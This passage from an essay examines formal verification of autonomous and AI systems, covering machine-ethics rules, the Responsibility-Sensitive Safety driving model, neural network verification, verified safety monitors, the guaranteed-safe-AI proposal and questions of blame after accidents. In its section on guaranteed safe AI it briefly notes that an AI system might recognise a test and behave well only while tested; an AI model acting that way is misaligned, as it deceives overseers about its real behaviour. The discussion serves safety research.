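lights on (−1) → people can see → people leave → people are safe (+10)
```

The total is +9, so the house should turn on the lights and get everyone out, but it did not attempt an evacuation. The program treats one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Nobody could have found the way out without the lights, so having the lights on, which counts as a bad consequence, was a means to a good one, which the principle forbids.

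The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to correct it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the cost to the use of electricity instead of to the lights:

```
lights on → people can see → people leave → people are safe (+10)
lights on → electricity used (−1)
```

The use of electricity is now a side effect. It does not help anyone leave, so the principle permits the evacuation. Both versions give electricity a small value and lives a much larger one. A householder could have approved either version without noticing that the first would leave the family in a burning house. Experts in this kind of reasoning wrote the first version and did not notice the problem either. Siu and colleagues' experiment, in which people tended to approve faulty specifications, suggests that most householders would do no better.

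Dennis and Fisher therefore propose checking two kinds of property. The first is that the program correctly applies its ethical theory, which often means that it always chooses the least bad option by its own ranking. They report a check showing that a robot following Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics chose a task that endangered itself only if every other task would have harmed a human or disobeyed an order. The second is that the program does the right thing in a particular scenario where people know what that is, for example that the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire, by day or night. Dennis and Fisher compare the first kind to verification and the second to validation.

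| Fault | Does checking for the least bad option catch it? | Does checking a scenario catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program sometimes picks the second-best plan | Yes | Only if it happens in that scenario |
| Somebody entered the ranks in reverse | No | Yes, if the scenario forbids hitting a crewed aircraft when the aircraft can turn left into the lights |
| The value for electricity is in the wrong place | No | Yes, if the scenario is a fire at night |
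| The camera misses a man in the grass | No | No |

Philosophers' disagreement about ethical dilemmas is only a limited problem for scenario checks, because most of the scenarios worth checking are not dilemmas. For example, nobody thinks a house should let its occupants burn to save electricity. A more serious weakness is that the checks cover only scenarios somebody has thought of, so makers should collect them from firefighters, nurses and pilots as well as programmers.

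### Recent work on machine ethics

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. Each rule has a default response and may have exceptions, and later exceptions override earlier ones. A separate program monitors the situation while the robot works and sends the robot the response the rules require.

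The researchers interviewed four experts in turn and revised the rules as they went. One rule stops the robot from giving out a patient's data without consent. Two experts thought this protected the patient's autonomy, while another thought it merely reflected a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted the legal explanation. The disagreement did not affect what the robot does, but people who accept the same rule for different reasons may want to change it in different ways when a new case comes up.

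In 750 randomly generated situations, the program gave the expected response every time, taking less than a tenth of a second on average. This is strong evidence that it applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good, because the researchers derived the expected responses from the same rules. Under one rule, when a patient has done too few repetitions of an exercise, the robot first encourages them and only then considers whether they have a physical problem, even if they stopped because of a sore knee. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid interrupting sessions needlessly, and they want a different part of the robot's software to handle severe problems. A physiotherapist might still prefer the robot to ask about the knee first.

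*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes using explicit ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, not only as a final filter. It demonstrates this with a short program that compares possible actions by numbered priorities. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100), while lying would violate truthfulness (priority 50). The program selects the lie without needing a special exception for attackers, and reports that it has violated truthfulness. If two actions violate the same priorities, the program reports that it cannot decide, so that a person can.

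Their list also has one "hard" rule, against discrimination, which takes precedence over everything else. Drechsler and Plump illustrate it with a case in which avoiding discrimination causes a minor inconvenience. But protection of life is not a hard rule, so if the only way to save somebody involved discrimination, the program would let that person die. They present the list only as an illustration, and anyone can change it. Still, a reader could easily approve "discrimination is never acceptable" and "life has the highest priority" without noticing what the two imply together, which a scenario check would reveal immediately.

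Other researchers have used different kinds of logic. Drechsler and Plump describe 2025 work by Priya and Rao on proving properties such as fairness for loan decisions and for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. They also describe a 2026 study in which Ghosh and Smith classified a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and model-checked its behaviour. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) puts into logic Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. It evaluates an action together with its purpose, whereas a ranking of outcomes leaves the purpose out. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical way of describing states and events, to check models of decisions under risk. It also mentions an "ethical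 Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The test can find bad rules, but its result depends on which ethicist the testers ask.

### A car that is never to blame

A car among human drivers can't avoid every accident. If it is in the middle lane of a busy motorway with vehicles on all sides, it can't stop one of them from hitting it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) note that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The three, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, wanted to prove instead that a car will never cause an accident. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

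They had also rejected road testing as the main evidence because it would take too long, the same reason Butler and Finelli gave about aircraft software. It would require about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the model needs a safe following distance. The worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as possible while the car behind is still accelerating. The distance is then:

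```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)
```

`v_r` and `v_f` are the speeds of the rear and front cars, `ρ` is the rear car's reaction time, and `a` is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at `b_r` or more, while the front car brakes at `b_f` or less. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

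Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), the reaction time is one second, the acceleration is 3 metres a second squared, and the front car brakes at 8. The result depends on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake:

```
b_r = 4:  30 + 1.5 + 33²/8  − 30²/16  ≈ 111 m
b_r = 6:  30 + 1.5 + 33²/12 − 30²/16  =  66 m
```

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond properly by braking at a rate of at least `b_r` once the reaction time is over, until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and no collision can happen until the distance becomes unsafe. The proper response then prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. If every road user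 kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of RSS rules that also covers two cars driving towards each other in the same lane. The cars share responsibility for avoiding a collision, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the car on the wrong side to brake harder.

### Choosing the numbers

Assuming each car is five metres long, a lane can carry about 1,500 cars an hour with gaps of 66 metres, but only about 930 with gaps of 111 metres. A company or road authority therefore has good reason to prefer the higher braking figure.

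But suppose the makers assume the car can brake at 6, and on a wet road it can brake at only 4. If it is following at 66 metres when the worst case happens, it hits the stopped front car at about 19 metres a second, or 69 kilometres an hour. The theorem is true for both braking figures, so the makers cannot use it to choose between them. The choice depends on how often roads are wet, how well owners look after their brakes, and how much risk the people in both cars should bear for the sake of faster traffic.

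Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than the model assumes, the proof no longer applies and there might be an accident. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would avoid this problem, but the car behind would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. With `b_r` at 6, the distance in the example would then be 122 metres. They argue that regulators should set these values, which may differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads. They are right, because a company that sells self-driving technology should not decide alone what strangers may expect of its cars.

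Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast, funded the project. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it can fail if the rear car brakes harder than the front one. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 5 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 9.6 metres, based on the rear car stopping just behind the front one. But the rear car is faster for the first few seconds and would close a gap of up to 14.7 metres, so it would hit the front car before either stopped. The theorem is not false, because the original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. However, an engineer who copied the formula without that condition could build a car that crashes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast supplied a correction.

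Their broader objection is that a car cannot determine the values the formula needs. The car in front may have upgraded brakes, while the car behind may have worn tyres or overheated brakes. Slopes and bends reduce how hard a car can brake. In snow, the front car may brake on a clear track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. Always assuming the worst case would make the car useless. With the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface, both at 25 metres a second, the safe distance is over half a kilometre, and other drivers would not tolerate a gap that long on a dry summer day.

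They propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety separately for each. The car would follow closely on a dry road and drop back as the temperature approached freezing, before it had detected any ice. But the car might select the wrong category. As with the uncrewed aircraft, safety therefore depends on a belief. If the car believes that an icy road is dry, it can crash even though the proof for dry roads is valid. The proposal is still useful because it identifies the belief that engineers need to test.

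*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, mentions a further assumption, "no comet", which excludes such freak events. Excluding comets is reasonable but excluding ice is not, and somebody has to decide about the cases in between, such as a boulder falling in front of the car ahead.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, adopted the idea of explicit assumptions but did not make the RSS formula compulsory. It lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that developers must make assumptions about, including how hard the car ahead may brake and how long others take to react, but it does not set the values. Developers who follow it have to state a braking figure, which regulators and critics can dispute, but they still choose that figure themselves unless a regulator intervenes.

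### Blameless collisions

Under RSS, a car is responsible for a collision if it did not respond properly to the danger. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, and the rear car, following at 66 metres, brakes at 6. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at nearly 12 metres per second. The rear car did everything the model required, so it is not to blame, but its passengers may still be injured.

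Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye write that a car should be cautious enough to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes, and their fifth rule requires it to avoid an accident when it safely can. But the needs of the proof influenced how much compensation they required. They also considered requiring a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. This could conflict with braking for the car ahead, and resolving the conflict would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. They kept to definitions that let the car handle each of the other vehicles separately. That is a sensible engineering decision, but it leaves out a courtesy that some drivers would expect.

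A self-driving car might brake hard whenever a plastic bag blows across the road. Drivers who are following too closely run into it, and under the first rule they are at fault. If this happens once, the makers can fairly blame those drivers. If the makers know from their records that it happens fifty times a year, they also know that their cars regularly get people hurt, and that gentler braking or better recognition of plastic bags would prevent many of the injuries. The makers still have a duty to prevent harm they can foresee, even when other people share the blame. They should therefore count all the collisions their cars are involved in, not just those for which their cars are at fault under the model.

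## Verifying systems that contain trained neural networks

The uncrewed aircraft landed on a man in long grass because its perception software classified the field as empty. Such software now usually contains a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers give it many pictures labelled "person" or "no person", and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match the labels.

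Charisi and colleagues observe that working downwards from rules suits problems that people fully understand and can formally specify. Makers tend to train a network when they can't specify the problem this way. For the infusion pump, the property was `rate ≤ limit`. Nobody can write the equivalent formula for the camera, which would have to be true of exactly those pixel grids that show a person, whether standing, sitting in a wheelchair or lying in grass.

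An engineer can read the pump's one line and see why it works, but can't do the same with a network, whose parameters are thousands or millions of numbers. The network is still an exact mathematical formula, and verifiers make use of that.

### Bounds and robustness

A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A very common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is an invented network with one input, `x`, and two such nodes:

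```
a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x + 1)
y = b − a
```

Suppose `x` lies between −1 and 1, and the makers want to prove that `y` never exceeds 1. A rough calculation puts `a` between 0 and 1 and `b` between 0 and 2, so `y` is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it combines the largest `b` with the smallest `a`, which never occur together. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the claim for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. If `x` is negative, `a` is 0 and `y` is `x + 1`, which is less than 1. Otherwise `y` is `(x + 1) − x`, which is exactly 1.

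Each ReLU node can double the number of cases, so 300 nodes could produce 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers therefore use rough bounds to eliminate as many cases as possible, and split a node into its two cases only when necessary. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

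Someone also has to choose the property. For pictures, the usual substitute for "this is a pedestrian" is local robustness. A network is robust at a picture `x` if small changes never alter its answer:

```
for every x′:  if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i,  then label(x′) = label(x)
```

Robustness is useful, because attackers can fool many networks with changes too slight for people to notice. But a robust network can still be wrong. It can label a photograph of a child "empty road" and give the same label to every almost identical photograph. The proof also covers only pictures that are almost identical to `x`. If the child takes a step to the left, many pixels change by much more than `δ`. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test problem in which a robot's camera moves by as little as a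 hundredth of a millimetre.

Another of the competition's problems uses a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings. The verifier then tries to prove that the estimated distance is close to the chosen one. This property is much nearer to what a driver cares about. However, the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and somebody has to judge whether those pictures resemble real roads.

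A developer with a robustness proof can honestly claim something like "for these 500 labelled photographs, no change of up to 1 per cent in any pixel alters the network's answer". Claiming that the car recognises pedestrians requires different evidence. Whoever chose the photographs is responsible for whether they include people in wheelchairs, and whoever decides where the car may drive is responsible for whether the streets there resemble the photographs.

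### The aircraft networks

Verification of neural networks became practical on a system whose inputs have clear meanings, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

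Testers had earlier put the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that this cannot rule out errors between the tested points. They checked ten properties with their tool, Reluplex. One of them says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict":

```
1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,  v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960
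    ⟹  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

Here `ρ` is the distance in feet, `θ` is the direction of the intruder and `ψ` its heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in under eight hours.

The property does not guarantee that the system prevents head-on collisions. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of three degrees a second would move the aircraft about 22 feet sideways. A system that gave its first warning at 1,800 feet would satisfy the property, but the aircraft might well still collide. Katz and colleagues did not claim that the property prevents collisions, and they left it to later work to verify that following the system's advice does.

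Not all ten properties held:

| Property | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 | |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | Judged acceptable |
| With a large difference in height, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time | |
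| With a large difference in height, after advising a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False | Retraining planned |

The second row is awkward because somebody decided, after the proofs had failed, that the behavior was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Accepting this may have been the right decision, but if developers drop every property that fails and publish only the rest, a list of proved properties will always look perfect. Developers should publish the failures, as Katz and colleagues did.

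As the last row shows, a network's makers have to prove all of its properties again after retraining, because retraining can change any parameter. In ordinary code, a programmer can correct one part of a well-designed program, and proofs about the other parts can remain valid.

*Reluplex* examined single pieces of advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters, in which an aircraft follows the advice, moves, and gets new advice. It found that the system could let aircraft collide. The networks were a prototype, so this is not evidence against systems in service, but it shows that a developer who has proved properties of a network may claim only those properties. The engineers who put the network in an aircraft have to show that its advice keeps aircraft apart.

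### How large a network

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 sets of problems for 2025, including these:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties, with under two minutes for each |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Whether tiny changes to a picture alter its label |
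| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | The same |
| VGGNet-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | Whether changing one pixel, several or all of them alters the label |

These are the sizes of the networks that researchers proposed as tests, and a tool could fail on any particular problem. Verifiers can attempt some questions about a network of 138 million parameters, but saying they can handle such networks would be misleading. Some kinds of network are also harder to verify than others. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are so hard to verify that the researchers who proposed them as tests shrank them until they labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. Language models commonly have billions of parameters.

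In the main part of the 2025 competition, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 55 of these came from a tool whose maker openly describes its positive answers as unsound. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not another because the machines round numbers differently. A developer should therefore name the verifier and the hardware along with the property. The competition did not require proofs that a separate program can check, but Kaulen and colleagues hope to require them eventually.

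*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited entries for the next round, due to take place in Lisbon in July 2026, and expressed interest in both networks and "systems built from them". If a network is too large to verify, the surrounding system may be the only part anyone can prove much about.

### A verified guard around an unverified network

The proof for the pump's improved line, `rate := min(requested, limit)`, required no assumptions about the request. The makers could therefore let a neural network make the requests instead of a nurse, and the theorem would still hold. The line would then work as a verified monitor between the network and the patient.

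Often a fixed limit is not enough, because the safe action depends on the situation. Imagine an insulin pump whose network chooses each dose. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much can kill. The monitor reads the blood sugar `g` from a sensor. It also knows `D`, the most that earlier doses can still lower it, and `k`, the most that one new unit can lower it. It permits a dose of `u` units only if:

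```
g − D − k·u ≥ 4
```

If the network outputs a dose above the permitted limit, a backup controller takes over and gives no insulin. The proof of safety is by induction. Each permitted dose leaves the patient in a state from which the backup can still prevent low blood sugar, so if the patient starts in such a state, blood sugar never falls below 4 mmol/L. The proof does not depend on the network's size or on understanding how it works.

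All this depends on the sensor being accurate. With `g` at 10 and both `D` and `k` at 2, the monitor allows up to 2 units. If the true value is 7, those 2 units can bring the patient down to 1, and the patient may lose consciousness and die. The monitor still meets its specification in this case, and the network offers no protection because it reads the same sensor.

The makers can allow for a sensor error of up to `e` by requiring `g − e − D − k·u ≥ 4`. If `e` is 3, the largest dose in the example drops to half a unit, and the patient's blood sugar falls no lower than 4 despite the bad reading. But the monitor also stops the network from bringing blood sugar below 7 when the sensor is right, or below 10 when it reads 3 too low. Years of high blood sugar damage the eyes and kidneys, so choosing `e` is a medical decision that a programmer should not make alone.

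A monitor can also check for signs that its assumptions are false. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recommend this for self-driving cars, with a backup system that meets fewer safety rules in a wider range of conditions. The insulin monitor could stop the pump if the reading jumps by 3 in a minute, which probably means a faulty sensor. It would miss a sensor that drifts slowly, and it could not detect that the patient had gone for a long run, which lowers blood sugar without any insulin.

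This approach works best when a simple measurement reveals the danger. A monitor that protects pedestrians must first detect them, which was the task nobody could specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole car instead of for its camera software. "The car never hits anyone" is easier to state than "this picture shows a person", but proving it still requires an assumption about how well the car detects people. A separate radar that responds to any solid object would help, as long as fog or dirt does not disable both sensors at once.

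The insulin pump's makers may claim that, whatever the network requests, no dose will take the patient's blood glucose below 4 if the sensor is accurate to within 3 and insulin acts no more strongly than `k`. The sensor's manufacturer and the doctors who supplied `k` are responsible for their figures. The pump's makers are responsible for checking that those figures suit the patients who will wear the pump. They can't rely on the patient to notice bad readings, because the patient may be asleep.

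### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend such guarantees to AI systems far more capable than a pump's controller. They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for these systems, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave well only for its duration. Their proposal has three components:

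- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that harm never happens in the model, or an upper limit on its probability. As with the insulin monitor, it is enough to check what the AI system proposes to do, without understanding the system itself.

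They acknowledge that the world model may be wrong, and show how to allow for it. If the chance that the model fails is at most `ε` at each step, a property proved for `n` steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least `(1 − ε)ⁿ`. Suppose the system takes one step a second and `ε` is one in a million:

```
after one day     (86,400 steps):      (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ 0.92
after thirty days (2,592,000 steps):   (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ 0.07
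```

The 7 per cent figure is a lower limit, and most errors in a model may do no harm, but few people would call it a guarantee. For a system that runs for years, the makers need either an extremely accurate model or a further argument that its errors are usually harmless.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson objected to such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with complete rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that gives medical advice, whose world model would include the human body. To prove that a treatment will not harm a patient, the verifier would need to know how the drug acts on every organ and the state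 of that patient's organs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology and compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. But they argue that a model can be cautious without being complete. For example, instead of predicting what a person will do, it can list everything the person might do, and the verifier can check every possibility. This is a good reply when the list is manageable, but otherwise caution can rule out anything useful, as with the self-driving car that had to stay half a kilometre behind the next one in case of ice.

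They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to stop it. That doesn't follow, because a safety proof has to cover every route to harm, including those nobody has thought of, while a dangerous plan needs only one that works. The planner can also correct its mistakes along the way.

They also reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that with a world model those beliefs are at least written down. This is true and a real advantage, but it is a better defense of the method than of the word "guaranteed". A proof can't account for anything its model leaves out, while a drug trial can reveal a side effect that nobody thought of.

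The proposal is most convincing for narrow machines. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser's makers could prove, without any biology, that it refuses every sequence on a list. They may claim that much, but not that it cannot make anything dangerous, because an unlisted sequence might be dangerous. The biologists who keep the list are responsible for making sure it covers the dangerous sequences, and they need the time and money to keep it up to date.

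A developer of a general-purpose AI system could honestly claim, at most, that the probability of certain harms is below some figure according to a stated model, and give reasons for trusting that model. Dickson's objection does not refute this claim, only the stronger claim that such a system has been proved harmless.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple went on to run a programme based on these ideas at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

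The plan has since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency stopped funding specialised AI for the programme because general models were likely to acquire the same abilities soon. ARIA later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on free tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and hardware. It ends in late 2027, and physical systems such as energy grids remain a later aim.

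ARIA's stated reasons for this change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, though critics may see it as a victory for Dickson. The new targets are also easier to model than a human body. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these. She wants diverse groups of the people affected, rather than engineers alone, to deliberate about how much risk is acceptable, with mathematical bargaining methods to combine their preferences when they disagree. The aim is for specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Dalrymple and colleagues likewise thought that collective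 deliberation should ideally set the limits on risk.

This is better than leaving the decision to developers, but it leaves open who has the final say. One of ARIA's ideas is a verified firewall for water systems and power grids. Suppose its specification is to block every command without a valid digital key. If an engineer's key expires during a flood, the firewall will meet its specification by blocking the order to start the pumps. People who live by the river may want an emergency exception, while security officials may fear that attackers would use it. A bargaining formula can combine their preferences only after someone has decided whom to ask and how much weight each group gets. If the developers make that decision because nobody else has, they should tell the people by the river that they made it.

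## Deciding who answers when a verified system does harm

A proof can show that part of a system did what its specification required, which helps investigators find the decision that led to the harm, but it does not transfer responsibility. Whether the person who made that decision is to blame still depends on whether they contributed to the outcome, knew or could have known what might happen, and were free to act differently.

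The view closest to the truth is that a proof counts only as evidence that the system's makers took care. Three stronger views each fit some accidents. One holds that the proof passes responsibility to whoever wrote the specification, another that everyone who built or relied on the system shares responsibility, and a third that nobody is left to bear it.

### Blaming the specification's authors

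If a program provably meets its specification, the programmers seem to have done their job, so any remaining mistake must be the specification writer's. This reasoning fits the case of the infusion pump that killed a child fairly well, because the code kept the rate at or below 10 and the decision that mattered was setting the limit at 10.

The same reasoning can shift responsibility further, to the user. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. As long as a machine works as the manufacturer specified, its operator is responsible for what it does, because the operating manual lets the operator predict and control it. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which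 case the manufacturer is. By this reasoning, if the pump was proved to have kept to its specification, the nurse would be responsible for the child's death.

But a specification gives people control only if they know what it contains and can act on it. Everyone knows what candles do, whereas the hospital did not know that the pump had the same limit for every patient.

The people who wrote the specification may not meet the conditions for blame either. If the sales department had assured them that only adult wards would buy the pump, they would have a fairly good excuse. A programmer who noticed that 10 was too high for children, said nothing and proved the code correct would have no such excuse. Some accidents have causes unrelated to the specification, such as an unverified program that runs the pump's motor too fast.

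### Sharing it among everyone involved

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, by which she meant that people step forward to answer for harm they have caused through some fault of their own. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes back over the four barriers to accountability that she described. Verification affects three of them:

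| Barrier | How it works | What verification changes |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people build a system that nobody can tell whose fault caused the harm | It involves more people, such as the specification's authors, but may clear others |
| Bugs | People treat errors as a natural hazard of programming | Some errors become avoidable, so leaving them in may be negligent |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine, which cannot bear blame | People may clear the machine and blame the nearest human |
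| Ownership without liability | Companies own software but disclaim liability for it in the licence | Nothing, as verified software can carry the same disclaimer |

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* observes that new tools can make a bug that once seemed inevitable count as sloppy work. Proofs that are easy to produce do this for many programming errors. Machine learning has the opposite effect, because its errors are easier to present as inevitable. If developers expect a program to diagnose skin cancer correctly 94 per cent of the time, they can describe each misdiagnosis as part of the expected 6 per cent.

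Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If two managers ignore a warning that either could have acted on, neither is less to blame because the other ignored it too. But people are not to blame just because they contributed to a system or relied on it. The nurse, for example, relied on the pump and had no reason to think its limit was wrong for a child.

When everybody shares responsibility, one person often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

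One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covered how well the crew and the automation would work together in an emergency, although research had shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certificate, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. A proof can shift blame onto the operator in the same way, as it could for the nurse whose pump was advertised as "formally verified".

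In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car being tested in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the woman, and that the car's built-in safety features, which might have stopped it in time, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. The driver had been looking down before the crash and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A person in the crumple zone may therefore be at fault, but it is a mistake to stop looking for others who may share responsibility once that person has been found.

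People do not always blame the operator. When the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine became public, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that by then, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A company that announces on the day of an accident that its software was verified may be telling the truth, but it is also influencing whom people suspect before anyone has investigated.

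### When nobody seems to be left

Matthias argues that machines that learn upset the ordinary division of responsibility between operator and manufacturer. People are responsible only for what they have enough knowledge of and control over, and nobody has enough of either when a machine keeps changing its behaviour while in use. He calls this a responsibility gap. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic patterns. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

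He also considers whether it would help if the manufacturer proved that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest possible overall waiting time. The lifts learn by trial and error, so they will still make mistakes on the way, and the proof gives nobody control over a particular mistake.

That is right about a theorem on long-run performance, but a different theorem could help. The manufacturer could add a simple program that overrides the learned one whenever somebody has waited four minutes, and prove that a working lift then always arrives within five. This would be like the verified monitor on the insulin pump, and the manufacturer would not have to predict what the lifts will learn. Even if Matthias is right that tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are beyond "simple, verifiable algorithms", such an algorithm can sometimes limit the harm that a complicated one does.

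If the lifts have no such limit, somebody decided to sell them without it, and the executive can demand a reason. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. It deserves more weight than he gives it, because people make most decisions about learning machines before an accident: whether to let the machine keep learning after the sale, where to use it, and what limits to set. Van de Poel and Sand's transport director is likewise responsible for hiring qualified drivers, despite not controlling each turn of the wheel.

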